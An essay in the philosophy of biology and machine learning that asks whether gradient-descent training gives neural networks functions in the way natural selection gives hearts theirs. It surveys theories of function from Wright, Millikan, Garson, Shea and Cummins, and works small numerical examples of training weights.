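# Whether gradient-descent training gives neural networks functions and purposes

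## Thermostats, trained networks and the question of purpose

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Engineers start with random numbers rather than choosing them by hand, measure how far the program's outputs are from the ones they want, then use a procedure called gradient descent to change every number slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. After enough repetitions, the program may translate German, recognise pandas or hold a conversation, but its makers often cannot explain in detail how it does so.

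Philosophers have long asked what makes it true that a thing is *for* something. Hearts are for pumping blood and thermostats are for regulating heat, while a pebble on a beach isn't for anything. A common answer is that hearts are for pumping because pumping is why animals with hearts lived to leave descendants with hearts. Training a network seems similar, in that some arrangements lasted because of what they did. Does a trained network then have purposes in the way that a heart does, beyond whatever its makers and users want from it? A thermostat is a helpful comparison because it behaves in an orderly and useful way, yet seems to owe its purpose entirely to people.

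### A purpose that comes from people

An old-fashioned wall thermostat contains a strip made of two metals that expand at different rates, so the strip bends as the temperature changes. When the room cools far enough, the moving end of the strip touches a fixed contact, current flows, and the heater starts. As the room warms, the strip bends back, the contact opens, and the heater stops. A lever changes the temperature at which the switch closes by shifting the strip slightly.

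The thermostat has a purpose in the sense that its maker built it to control heaters and its owner hung it on the wall to keep the room warm. According to the philosopher Karen Neander, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* entry describes, a made thing has a function if its designer believes or hopes that it will have some effect and picks it for that effect. Someone who bangs in a nail with the heel of a shoe gives the heel a hammer's function on the spot, even if no heel has ever been used that way before.

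Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, uses the thermostat to explain the philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between two kinds of cause. When the temperature in a house falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit, the drop is the triggering cause that makes the heater come on. But the drop does not explain why the thermostat turns on the heater rather than the washing machine. It does so because someone connected it to the heater, and that act is the structuring cause. The answer is more mixed for a trained network, because people wrote the training procedure and chose the data, but no one picked the value of any particular weight.

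In 1943 the mathematician Norbert Wiener and two colleagues proposed that purposeful behaviour is behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which a system responds to its distance from a target by reducing that distance. A thermostat does this, so by their standard it has a purpose of its own, regardless of who wired it. *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that this account of purpose in living things has since fallen out of favour. Still, the example shows that behaviour alone does not distinguish a thermostat from a heart.

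The other complication is that thermostats have a history too. Ruth Millikan, whose 1984 book influenced much of this literature, holds that made things can get functions because people kept reproducing earlier ones for what they did, and factories keep making thermostats because the old ones kept rooms warm. Having a history therefore does not distinguish the network from the thermostat. But every step of the thermostat's history depended on somebody who wanted a warm room, and no individual thermostat ever had its wiring changed in response to how well it worked.

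### Function, accident and malfunction

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. Doctors find the sound useful, but nobody thinks hearts are for thumping. Pumping is the heart's function, while the thumping is an accident, in the sense that it happens without being what the heart is for. Similarly, noses hold up glasses well, but that isn't their function.

This difference is harder to explain than it seems. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Teleological Explanations* (2025) points out that, without appealing to a creator, it is unclear how a purpose could be among the causes of a heart. If it isn't, pumping is just one more thing that hearts do. William Harvey named pumping as the heart's chief function in 1616, more than two centuries before Darwin, so people can evidently recognise a function without a theory of what functions are. Natural selection offers such a theory. *Function and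 Teleology* compares the heart to a car's windscreen wipers. The manufacturer put the wipers on the car because they can clear water. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped, and the sound they made played no part. In both cases an effect helps explain why the thing is there, but only with the wipers did anyone have that effect in mind.

Anything with a function can malfunction. One function of the pineal gland, a small gland in the brain, is to secrete melatonin. Suppose Joe's gland can't. On the notion of function that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes, his gland still has that function but fails to perform it, whereas a pebble that secretes no melatonin isn't failing at anything. A function in this sense sets a standard of success, but it doesn't follow that anyone ought to do anything when that standard isn't met. For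 example, a mosquito's mouthparts can malfunction without anyone being obliged to fix them.

On one view, a history of selection or learning can by itself set up standards of this kind. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, calls this one of the most powerful ideas in modern philosophy of mind. He extends it to machines, arguing that training preserves the combinations of weights (the network's adjustable numbers) that have the right effects and modifies the others. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) similarly proposes that we can read the finished weights as encoding the functions the model was selected to perform, much as evolved structures encode theirs.

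*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) denies that AI systems have any values of their own. It argues that because they don't produce their own components or have to keep themselves going, they can at best form goals that serve a goal their user has given them. But it also describes machine learning as an automated form of selection. Those who think a history of selection is enough to give a system purposes may therefore agree with the paper about what training is like and still disagree about purposes, because the paper also requires a living, self-maintaining body.

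### What one step of training does

*Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) uses a simplified network with 42 weights and 10 biases. A weight is a number that multiplies a signal passing from one unit of the network to another, and a bias is a number that a unit adds to the signals it receives. The network's output depends on its input and on all 52 of these numbers. The networks behind chatbots have many billions of weights and biases.

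Training improves the weights by using the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the output is and changes whenever the weights change. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) uses the usual picture of a landscape where each point is a choice of weights and the height of the ground is the loss. The gradient at a point gives the direction of steepest ascent and how steep it is. Gradient descent takes a step in the opposite direction.

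The smallest possible network multiplies its input, x, by a single weight, w. Suppose w is 0.5, x is 2 and the right answer is 3.

- The output is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is 2 too low. Squaring the error gives a loss of 4.
- The gradient of the loss with respect to w is 2 × (output − target) × x, that is 2 × (−2) × 2 = −8. The minus sign means that the loss falls as w goes up.
- With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 0.5 − 0.05 × (−8) = 0.9.
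- The output is now 1.8 and the loss is 1.2 squared, or 1.44.

A second step takes w to 1.14 and the loss to about 0.52. The steps shrink as w approaches 1.5, where the output would be exactly 3. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) warns that small steps make progress slow and that large ones can overshoot or even make things worse and worse. In this example, a step size of 0.3 would have moved the weight to 2.9 and raised the loss to 7.84.

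Real training adjusts all the weights this way at once. A method called backpropagation computes the gradient for each weight efficiently, and engineers usually average the gradients over a small random batch of examples before each step instead of using one example or the whole collection. The arithmetic is otherwise the same. The formula contains a weight, an input, a target and a step size, and one cannot tell from these alone whether training is also the kind of history that gives hearts their function.

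### Kinds of training

In supervised learning, each example comes with the correct answer. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, was trained to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. It assigned a probability to every category, the training program compared these with the true label, and gradient descent adjusted the weights so that the right label would get a higher probability next time. AlexNet's outputs did not affect which picture came next, and Butlin puts great weight on this fact.

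Language models start with pre-training, in which the network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). The correct answer is the token that comes next in the text, so people don't have to label anything. Having a correct answer for each prediction makes pre-training very close to supervised learning. The result is a base model, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generally not yet fit for practical use. It continues text well but has not been trained to follow instructions.

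Post-training is all the training that comes after pre-training. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a sequence in which developers first train the model on pairs of instructions and good responses, which is supervised learning again, and then adjust it further to fit what people want, with or without reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning replaces the correct answer with a reward, a number that scores what the system did, and makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A well-known system from 2015 learned to play Atari games with the game score as its reward. Its outputs affected what it saw next, because moving the joystick changes the screen, and a move that earns nothing now may be the only way to reach points later. For language models the reward can be as simple as the 1 or 0 used in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates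 Learning* (2025). In one method the paper considers, the model generates answers, the procedure discards those that scored 0, and the model then trains on the rest by ordinary next-token prediction.

### The questions in order

Whether a network has purposes is too broad a question to answer directly. It contains at least seven narrower questions, and answering yes to any one of them doesn't settle the next.

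1. What gives anything a function? Some theories point to history and others to what a part now contributes to the whole. Even someone who settles on history has so far learned nothing about networks, only what to look for in their past.

2. Is gradient descent a history of the right sort? Evolution works on populations, in which some organisms leave more offspring than others. In the worked example there was a single weight that went from 0.5 to 0.9. It had no rivals and left no copies, and one has to decide whether that matters.

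3. If training does select, what does it select for? Every heart that ever pumped also thumped. Training data are full of such pairings, and a network that does well by using one feature may carry others along with it.

4. Which internal states have a job? Training may have shaped AlexNet as a whole to label pandas correctly. Whether there is some state inside it that goes with pandas, and whether training gave that state control over the output for that very reason, is something one has to find out by looking. (Dretske demanded a learning history of this kind, which is why he left thermostats out.)

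5. Under what description does the state or the system have its function? One can describe a language model as having the function of predicting words, or perhaps as having functions that concern the things the words are about. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) takes up this problem for teleosemantics, the family of theories on which what a state represents depends on what it has the function of doing. On such theories a model can talk about the world only if it has functions directed at things in the world, and some philosophers have doubted that a task that stays within language could supply them.

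6. Does the function amount to a goal? The heart has a function and pursues nothing. Butlin says the same of AlexNet, which performs the function of classifying images without being an agent, and argues that goals require a more particular kind of learning.

7. What will the system do now? Joe's pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin and secretes none. In the same way, a correct account of what training made a network for may be a poor guide to its current disposition, meaning what it would do across the situations it might meet, including ones unlike any in training.

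A negative answer is not always final either. If gradient descent fails to meet one theory's conditions for function, it may still meet another's, and the dispute then returns to the first question. A system without goals may well still have functions and be able to malfunction.

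## Theories of function and the conditions they set

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright defined function by two conditions. The function of X is Z if (1) X is there because it does Z, and (2) Z is a consequence of X's being there. The heart's pumping meets both conditions, but its thumping meets only the second.

Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright with starting a slow convergence among philosophers. Earlier writers such as Carl Hempel had hoped to deduce from a thing's function that the thing must be present. That never worked for hearts, because an artificial pump would do just as well. Wright thought an explanation only has to rule out some of the alternatives, and that we can sometimes do this by citing one of a thing's effects.

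The definition turned out to be too broad. *Wright on functions* (Boorse 1976) gives the best-known counterexample. A gas hose in a laboratory springs a leak, and the scientist who would have mended it breathes the gas and passes out. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because the leak is there. The leak meets both conditions of the definition, but releasing gas is surely not its function. Godfrey-Smith adapts another of Boorse's cases, in which a small stone props up a larger rock in a fast stream. The water would carry the small stone away if it weren't propping up the rock.

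In both cases an effect explains why one particular thing has lasted. The theories below differ mainly over what else in a heart's history gives it a function. A weight in a neural network also lasts without leaving offspring, so a condition strict enough to exclude the stone might exclude the weight too.

### Copying and lineages

Ruth Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) gives a rough definition under which a thing can have a proper function F in two ways. F is its direct proper function if it is a copy of earlier things that did F and it exists because they did F. F is its derived proper function if something that already has the function F produced it as a way of getting F done.

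The direct kind takes some building up. Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, reconstructs it from Millikan's 1984 book roughly as follows.

1. One thing is a copy, or "reproduction", of another if it resembles the other in some respect because the other was that way. Had the original been different, the copy would have been different to match. A photocopy reproduces the marks on a page but not the thickness of the paper. Your left arm is not a reproduction of your parents' left arms, because if they had both lost theirs in childhood you would still have been born with one.
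2. Things that come from the same model by repeated copying make up what Millikan calls a reproductively established family. Genes form such a family. Hearts are not copies of hearts, but they form a family at one remove, since genes from a single family built them and building them is part of what those genes are for.
3. A member of a family has F as a direct proper function if some of its ancestors did F, if having the family's shared character made doing F more likely than lacking it, and if that correlation helps explain why the family spread.

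The leak and the stone fail at the first step. The last step excludes odder cases, such as the earth's orbit. The earth's position and speed this year would have been different if they had been different last year, so its orbit reproduces itself in Millikan's sense. But the orbit fails the last step, since no rival orbits lost out to it because of what it did.

Since ancestry decides what family a thing belongs to, a heart too deformed to pump is still a heart and still has the function of pumping. Millikan thinks definitions in terms of present abilities get such cases wrong. She finds it absurd to ask what a can opener that doesn't work must have in common with one that does in order to count as a can opener, since one built on a completely new principle may be a can opener and never open a can.

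History also determines what she calls normal conditions, the circumstances in which past items succeeded. Her example is a mouse called Amos, who is disposed to run from cats, though not underwater or without oxygen. The normal conditions for running away are those in which it helped earlier mice. If someone threw every mouse except Amos into outer space, mice would usually be in space, and Amos's main disposition there would be to explode, so we can't define normal conditions as the ones mice are usually in.

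This account implies, counterintuitively, that an exact double of you, formed by accident a moment ago, would have a heart-like organ with no function. Millikan accepts this because she is offering a theoretical definition, like the definition of water as H2O, and such a definition can override what people would be inclined to say about strange cases. She argues that Harvey could recognise the heart's function without knowing about natural selection, just as people could recognise water before there was any chemistry.

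Godfrey-Smith counts only recent episodes of selection when he assigns functions. A trait may have spread for one reason and lasted for another, and he bases its present function on the later reason. For a network trained in several stages, counting only recent selection could change which functions it has.

Karen Neander's 1991 version is narrower. As quoted by Bourrat (2021) in *Function, persistence, and selection*, she holds that the function of an organism's part is to do whatever parts of that type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and so caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the part. Inclusive fitness counts benefits to relatives, so a worker bee's sting can have the function of defending the hive even though the worker leaves few or no offspring. A neural network has no genes or ancestors in this sense, so on Neander's view its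 functions would have to come from its designers' choices, as she thinks the functions of other artifacts do.

### How something new can have a function

Suppose a chameleon climbs onto a leaf of an unusual green and turns the same green. The colour seems to be for hiding the animal, even though no chameleon has been that colour before. Millikan needs her second route to explain this, and Roloff goes through the steps in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*.

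The mechanism that rearranges the pigments in the skin has an ordinary direct function, which it owes to the chameleon's ancestors. But the function is relational: the mechanism is supposed to produce a colour that matches whatever the animal is sitting on. Once the animal is on the leaf, the leaf settles what the match has to be, and the mechanism acquires the adapted function of producing this particular green. The green pattern on the skin then has a derived function of its own, which is to hide the chameleon from predators. (Some of a chameleon's colour changes may really be signals to other chameleons. Roloff uses the example only to show how the definitions work.)

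A product inherits only the functions that its producer performs by making it. The pigment mechanism hides the animal by making a pattern, so the pattern inherits the function of hiding the animal, but it would not inherit an unrelated function of the mechanism. If the mechanism goes slightly wrong and the skin comes out brown, the brown pattern is still supposed to hide the animal on that leaf, even though it fails to. If the mechanism goes badly wrong, it may be unclear whether the result has a function at all, and Millikan allows for such borderline cases.

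The same reasoning extends to thought. Critics have objected that natural selection can't have given anyone a mental state with a function concerning democracy or microwave ovens. Roloff replies that a mechanism for forming concepts could have the relational function of forming a concept of whatever the person has just come across. If that is democracy, the new concept has the derived function of collecting information about democracies, even though democracy played no part in the mechanism's evolution.

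Millikan means her theory to cover artifacts as well as organs, so the derived route is important for trained networks. If a training program has the function of producing networks that classify images, a network it produces could inherit the function of classifying images, whether or not anything inside the network went through selection. That would leave open what the training program is for and where it got that function. One worry is that the function comes from the engineers, as the thermostat's does.

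### Lasting without being copied

Parts of the brain can apparently acquire functions during a single life. When several nerve cells connect to the same target, their synapses (connections) may compete until only one remains. In a newborn rat, several motor neurons connect to each muscle fibre, but two weeks later only one is still connected. The remaining synapse outlasted the others but did not reproduce.

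Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, thinks this is enough. He defines a trait's function as whatever it did that helped it be copied more than the alternatives in the same population, or outlast them. Copying covers every case that the older selected effects theories covered, and outlasting, which Garson calls differential retention, extends the definition to synapses.

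Garson argues from parity. People think natural selection gives hearts a function because it accounts for the difference between a function and a lucky accident, explains why the heart is there, and makes sense of a heart that has a function it can't perform. Garson claims that the history of a synapse does the same. He describes experiments from the 1960s in which kittens grew up with one eye covered. Over the following months, most neurons in their visual cortex came to respond only to the open eye. Disuse alone can't explain this, because kittens deprived of sight in both eyes kept the normal number of neurons that respond to either eye. The synapses serving the open eye must have driven the others out. We can therefore explain why a particular synapse is there by saying that it carries visual information to the rest of the brain, which is the same sort of explanation we give for hearts.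 Anyone who accepts this explanation for hearts needs a reason to reject it for synapses, and Garson thinks no one has given a good reason for insisting on copying.

The argument assumes some form of the selected effects theory, so it has no force against someone who rejects that theory altogether. Garson grants that it would also be weaker if there were an independent case for the older theory, for example that biologists mean evolution by natural selection when they talk of functions.

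Garson's theory helps account for learning, though. When a rat finds that pressing a lever brings food and starts pressing it more often, Millikan has to regard each press as a copy of earlier presses. Garson finds it more natural to say that the rat's disposition to press the lever has outlasted its other dispositions. But he doesn't think every useful change in the brain creates a new function. Under Hebb's rule, the connection between two neurons grows stronger when one frequently activates the other. Garson holds that this alone at most amplifies existing functions, because it involves no competition. Gradient descent also strengthens and weakens connections, so anyone applying Garson's theory to it has to show that it involves more than this.

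In any case, applying the theory to a trained network would go beyond what Garson proposes. He offers it as a theory of biological function and says that it doesn't count against the theory if artifacts don't fit. The parity argument doesn't depend on living tissue, so one could try to extend it to a trained network. But Garson's reasons for those three demands come from how biologists talk, and one would have to show that the same demands make sense for a table of numbers.

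### Rocks on a beach

Waves wear away the soft rocks on a beach and leave the hard ones. If lasting longer than others is enough to establish a function, then hardness seems to have a function in rocks. Garson takes this objection from the philosopher Justine Kingsbury, and it raises the same problem as Boorse's.

Garson replies that selection always happens within a population, and that rocks scattered on a beach aren't one. Members of a population affect each other's chances of surviving or reproducing, but one scattered rock makes no difference to how long another lasts. Neander then suggests piling the rocks up, so that the hard ones grind down the soft ones whenever a wave comes in. Garson answers with a measure called linkage, which he borrows from John Matthewson, another philosopher of biology. Linkage is the number of pairs of members that affect each other, divided by the number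 of possible pairs. In a pyramid of ten rocks where each affects only its neighbours, 18 of the 45 pairs interact, for a linkage of 0.4. Garson says such a pile is not very much like a population. The synapses competing for a single muscle fibre have a linkage close to 1, because when one wins, all the others lose.

The result depends heavily on what one counts. Garson gets about 0.08 for a whole region of the brain's hippocampus, well below the figure for the pile of rocks. He isn't troubled, because he thinks the relevant population is the small group of synapses competing for one target. But he seems to know that because he already knows where the competition is, and it's not obvious how to find the right group in an unfamiliar system with billions of adjustable parts.

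Roloff concludes that Garson has no workable way of saying which set of things the selection happened in. In a pile of three rocks, each can touch both of the others, so the linkage is 1. Roloff also cites a critic who imagines a machine that shakes rocks in a container until the soft ones are dust, and there too every rock can hit every other. Peter Schulte has proposed counting only competitive interactions, where one member harms another's chances by improving its own. But predators do that to their prey, and the two don't belong to one population. The proposal also counts too much in the case of the synapses. They live or die with the animal, so they compete with that animal's rivals and with the neurons inside those rivals.

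Roloff distinguishes histories of copying from histories of mere survival. Copying can spread a trait through a population, while survival alone can only thin the population out. Copying also separates traits from one another, because an offspring can inherit one feature of its parent and lack another. When a rock or a synapse survives, nearly all of its features survive with it. Its survival explains why this individual is still around, but not why it has one trait rather than another. Natural selection was attractive because it offered the second kind of explanation. Roloff therefore calls functions gained by persistence marginal at best.

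Roloff gives synapses their functions by Millikan's second route instead. The brain probably has an evolved mechanism for strengthening connections that led to successful behaviour, and a connection that it strengthens inherits a derived function. Garson had already considered this solution and thought it convoluted, since Millikan first denies functions to things that don't reproduce and then grants them functions under a separate category. In the paper on relational functions, Roloff answers that a function to produce something that matches something else is an ordinary direct function, and that derived functions follow from it and so don't form a separate category.

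The disagreement makes little practical difference for brains, because both sides think the synapse has a function and mostly agree on what it is. They could disagree about a machine, because Garson's condition depends on whether parts of the machine competed, and Roloff's depends on whether the thing that adjusted the parts had a function of its own.

Bourrat instead accepts that the rocks have a function. He agrees with Garson that copying isn't necessary, but regards the population condition as just as arbitrary as the copying condition it replaced. Two plants at the edge of a desert may differ in how well they withstand drought, and selection can favour one of them without either affecting the other. Two strains of bacteria with more food than they can eat still undergo selection if one divides faster. And in many standard models in population genetics, individuals interact only with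 their neighbours, as the rocks in the pile do. Bourrat also thinks Garson's condition gives silly results, because small stones that every wave lifts and mixes would form a population while larger stones in a heap would not.

So hardness in rocks does have the function of resisting erosion, but very weakly. Bourrat suggests measuring how strong a function is by how much selection has changed a trait, and proposes the Price equation, a general formula from evolutionary theory, as the place to start. The part of the equation that deals with selection is

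change in the average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

where *z* is the trait, *w* is how well each individual did, *w̄* is the average of *w*, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to do better. To see it at work, take ten rocks, five with a hardness of 2 and five with a hardness of 4, so that the average is 3. Over a winter all the hard rocks survive and three of the soft ones don't. If *w* is 1 for a survivor and 0 for the rest, then *w̄* is 0.7 and the covariance is 0.3. Average hardness rises by 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43.

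That is a real effect of selection, but a limited one. Unless the rocks themselves change, their average hardness can never rise above 4, the hardness of the hardest rocks at the start. Organisms that reproduce can pass on a small improvement to many descendants, some of which improve on it again, and this is how eyes and hearts came about. Bourrat thinks this capacity to accumulate improvements makes some functions interesting and others trivial. His view won't satisfy readers who can't accept that rocks have functions at all, and it leaves open how strong a function has to be to be worth caring about.

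### Learning from feedback

Several defenders of these theories mention learning, but Fred Dretske designed his theory around it. On his account, an internal state gets the function of indicating something when learning gives it control over a movement *because* it indicates that thing. Godfrey-Smith points out that this fits Wright's formula neatly, since the state is where it is because of what it indicates. It doesn't fit Millikan's direct functions, because a state that one animal acquires by learning has no obvious ancestors that indicated the same thing. Garson complains that Dretske never clearly explained what this "recruitment" consists of, and suggests competition among synapses as one way it could happen.

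Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) handles the variety by listing the processes that can give rise to functions. According to Shea, an outcome is a "task function" of a system if it meets two conditions. The system has to produce the outcome robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. And some process has to have stabilised the outcome, so that the system produces it now partly because of what followed when it did so before. Natural selection is one such process. Learning from feedback is another, as when a baby's clumsy reaching sometimes ends with a toy in its hand and the movements that got it there become more frequent. Shea also includes cases where producing the outcome has helped an organism stay alive. For artifacts, deliberate design can stand in for any of these.

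The leaking hose fails the first condition, since it doesn't reach the same result by different means as circumstances change. Shea needs neither copies nor competitors for learned functions, so his account looks like the most promising one for a network trained on its errors. Its weak point is the list. Someone who doubts that training a machine belongs on it will want to know what the items have in common. If the answer is just that past consequences explain present behaviour, Shea's account is close to Wright's original one.

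### Functions without a history of selection

Robert Cummins rejects the assumption that a function has to explain why something is there. In *Functional Analysis* (1975), he imagines a stone that fell onto a zodiac mosaic when an ancient building collapsed. Local people have told the time by its shadow for centuries. Telling the time is now the stone's function, but this does not explain how the stone got there.

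For Cummins, scientists ascribe functions to parts to explain what a larger system can do. We can explain a factory's ability to make cars, for example, by breaking it down into simpler abilities of the workers and machines along the assembly line. Each one's function is whatever it does that contributes to that explanation. More exactly, a part *x* of a system *s* has the function of doing F, relative to an analysis of what *s* can do, if *x* can do F in *s* and the analysis correctly explains the system's ability partly by appealing to *x*'s ability to do F. The analysis is worth more when the parts are much simpler than the whole and their organisation explains much of what the whole can do. It therefore sounds strained to say that the heart's function is to supply the beat in the noise our circulation makes, because the statement fits a true analysis but there was hardly anything to analyse.

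Trained networks have functions of this kind. If a unit in an image classifier responds to curves, and this helps explain how the network recognises wheels, then detecting curves is the unit's function relative to that explanation. But the same would be true if someone had typed in every weight by hand, or if the weights had come out right by luck. Millikan objects that by this standard clouds have the function of making rain in the water cycle, though clouds aren't *for* anything, and that a heart too diseased to pump would lose its function. Godfrey-Smith thinks this account can allow for malfunction, because one can call a part malfunctioning if it can't do what others of its type do in such systems. This works well for hearts, but a unit in a network would have to be compared with the same unit in other copies of the model, or with itself before it was damaged.

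Godfrey-Smith recommends accepting both kinds of function and keeping them separate. The statement that the fatty sheath around a nerve fibre is for speeding up signals may be a claim about why the sheath exists or about how the brain works, and both claims may be true. Even a complete account of what a network's parts do would therefore not show whether training gave them a purpose.

The other main rival is the organizational account, which Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno developed in 2009. A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself. On this account, a part has a function if it helps to keep the whole going and the whole makes and maintains the part. The heart pumps blood that keeps the body alive, and the body repairs the heart. Garson notes that on such views the right sort of feedback loop is supposed to be enough to give a part a function, without selection.

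Training doesn't seem to create such a loop. A network's outputs do nothing to preserve its weights, which stay unchanged on a disk whether or not anyone runs the network. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* uses much the same point to deny that AI systems have values. If a popular chatbot earns the money that pays for its servers, the self-maintaining system is the company, and the chatbot has a function within it in the same way a delivery van would.

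### What each theory would require of training

The table takes each theory at its word, including those whose authors had only organisms in mind.

| Theory | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Wright | Some part of the network is there because of an effect it has. |
| Millikan, direct functions | The network or its parts are copies of earlier ones, and a shared feature spread because it made some effect more likely. |
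| Millikan, derived functions | Something with a function of its own produced the network as a way of performing that function. |
| Neander | Natural selection acting on genes, which training lacks. Any function comes from the designer's choice. |
| Garson | Variants affect one another's chances of lasting, and some outlast others because of what they do. |
| Bourrat | Some variants outlast others because of what they do, whether or not they interact. The function may be weak. |
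| Shea | Feedback on an outcome makes the system more apt to produce it, and the system does so robustly. |
| Cummins | Nothing in the training. A part's present abilities help explain what the network can do. |
| Organizational account | The network's activity helps maintain the system that maintains the network. |

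## Checking whether gradient descent is a selection process

In natural selection, competing organisms differ, some leave more offspring because of those differences, and the next generation looks more like the successful ones. The one-weight network had no competitors, because it was the only network. The training program calculated that increasing the weight would reduce the loss.

One could instead train the same network using two rival variants, one with w = 0.4 and one with w = 0.6. Both would receive an input of 2, for which the right answer is 3.

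- With w = 0.4 the output is 0.8, which is 2.2 too low, so the loss is 4.84.
- With w = 0.6 the output is 1.2, which is 1.8 too low, so the loss is 3.24.

Suppose we keep the second variant, discard the first, and continue from 0.6 by trying 0.5 and 0.7. This is selection on a very small scale, because both variants exist, they do different things, and one lasts because of what it did.

The two methods have a lot in common, though. The variants' losses differ by 3.24 − 4.84 = −1.6 and their weights by 0.2. Dividing the first by the second gives −8, exactly the gradient that the program calculated without making either variant. (With most losses the match would only be approximate.) If the program always moved the weight by 0.1 in the calculated direction, the weight would go through 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and so on up to 1.5, just as it does when someone tries both neighbours and keeps the better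 one. Engineers calculate the gradient because doing so takes much less computation. Trying two variants of each number would take 104 runs for one step of the 52-number network, whereas backpropagation finds every slope in one forward and one backward pass.

So two networks could have the same weight at every step of training even though only one of them had a history of selection. If functions require rivals, the weight has a function in one network but not in the other. It seems odd for that to depend on how the program worked out which way to change the weight. Defenders of historical theories have accepted odder results, such as Millikan's view that an accidental double of a person would have a heart with no function. But the double has no history at all, while in both networks every change was a response to an error. Whether the lack of rivals matters depends on what rivals are supposed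 to add. Garson's work on the brain gives the most detailed answer.

### Synapses with and without rivals

Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, distinguishes two ways in which activity shapes the connections between neurons. In neural selection, synapses affect one another's chances of lasting. In neural construction, the brain grows or strengthens connections as needed, and Hebb's rule is the standard example. He thinks only selection creates new functions.

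His main evidence for selection is the work on kittens with one eye covered, in which synapses serving the open eye seemed to drive out the others. Later experiments showed this happening. Within about a week, the fibres carrying signals from the covered eye were shorter and had fewer branches than those from the open eye. Other researchers altered the supply of a growth substance that target cells produce and synapses need to survive. When they added more, the cortex didn't divide into separate stripes for the two eyes, and when they removed it, connections from both eyes decayed. One would expect these results if synapses normally compete for a limited amount of the substance.

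The same experiments also show evidence of construction, since the fibres from the open eye grew longer and more branched than they do in a normal kitten. Garson accepts that the two processes often happen together and says nobody knows which is more common.

Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, thought that talk of selection in the brain was empty. Any theory of learning has some connections growing stronger and others weaker, so "almost everybody's theory could be called a theory of synaptic selection". Garson replies with an example of four neurons. A connects to C, and B connects to D. A and C often fire together, so their connection grows stronger, while B and D don't, so theirs weakens. One connection has gained and the other has lost, but neither made any difference to the other, and they might as well be in different people's brains. For selection, what happens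 to one has to affect how long the other lasts. (The effect can be helpful. Synapses that strengthen each other also count as a population for Garson, and one of them may still do better than the other.)

A gradient step doesn't quite match either process. Hebb's rule depends only on whether two neurons are active together. The gradient also depends on the error at the output, so a weight changes because of its effect on that error. But Garson doesn't think sensitivity to effects is enough. He criticises David Papineau and Godfrey-Smith for suggesting that a neural structure gets a function when learning reinforces it because of its effects, without requiring that learning reinforce it *over* some other structure. Without that requirement, he argues, nearly every self-strengthening connection in the brain would have a function, which is the problem of Boorse's leaking hose on a small scale.

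The weight in the one-weight network has no competitors, so by Garson's standard, training gives it no function. Larger networks have more places to look for a population of competitors.

### Rivals that never existed

If we know the gradient at w = 0.5, we know how networks with slightly different weights would perform. So one might say that these nearby settings are the population and that training selects among them.

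*Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a 2021 forum post, develops a version of this idea. It starts from the finding that the weights of very large networks change only slightly during training, so a straight-line approximation around the starting weights describes the network fairly well throughout. That approximation covers a large space of possible functions. In the post's picture, training rules out the functions that don't fit the data and then in effect picks one of the rest at random. A commenter objects that such approximations can't explain how individual neurons come to respond to new features, because they hold fixed what each neuron computes. The picture therefore leaves out something important even as a description of training.

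A more basic difficulty is that a setting no computer ever held has not done anything, so it can't have lasted or died out because of what it did. Hearts, by contrast, have the function of pumping because earlier hearts pumped. In the calculated run, no network with w = 0.6 ever gave an output of 1.2. Similarly, an engineer can calculate that a thick beam would hold and a thin one would break without the beams ever competing. If the rival settings are merely possible, gradient descent looks more like design than selection.

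The settings that did exist were 0.5, 0.9 and 1.14, in that order. They form something like a line of descent, because each depends on the one before. If the weight had started at 0.7, for example, the next value would have been 1.02. But each setting has exactly one successor, and a family in which every parent has one child can change a great deal over the generations without any selection.

A commenter in the forum thread *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023) suggests comparing gradient descent to the movement of a bacterium rather than to natural selection. *E. coli* swims fairly straight when there are more attractive chemicals around and tumbles randomly when there are fewer, which is enough to bring it to food. The comparison seems apt because a bacterium can do this with no others present. Its ability to swim this way has a function because of selection among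 its ancestors, but the place where it ends up doesn't have one.

### Circuits inside one network

Weights in the same network affect one another because they share a single error. Suppose a signal of 1 reaches the output by two routes, each of which multiplies it by two weights. On route A both weights start at 0.6, so the route contributes 0.36. On route B both start at 0.2, so it contributes 0.04. The output is therefore 0.4, but the right answer is 1. With a step size of 0.1, one step of gradient descent raises all four weights by 12 per cent. The weights keep growing in proportion until the contributions add up to 1, with 0.9 from A and 0.1 from B. Without A, route B would have grown until it contributed the whole 1. A's growth removes most of the error that would have made B grow, somewhat as one animal eats food that another needed.

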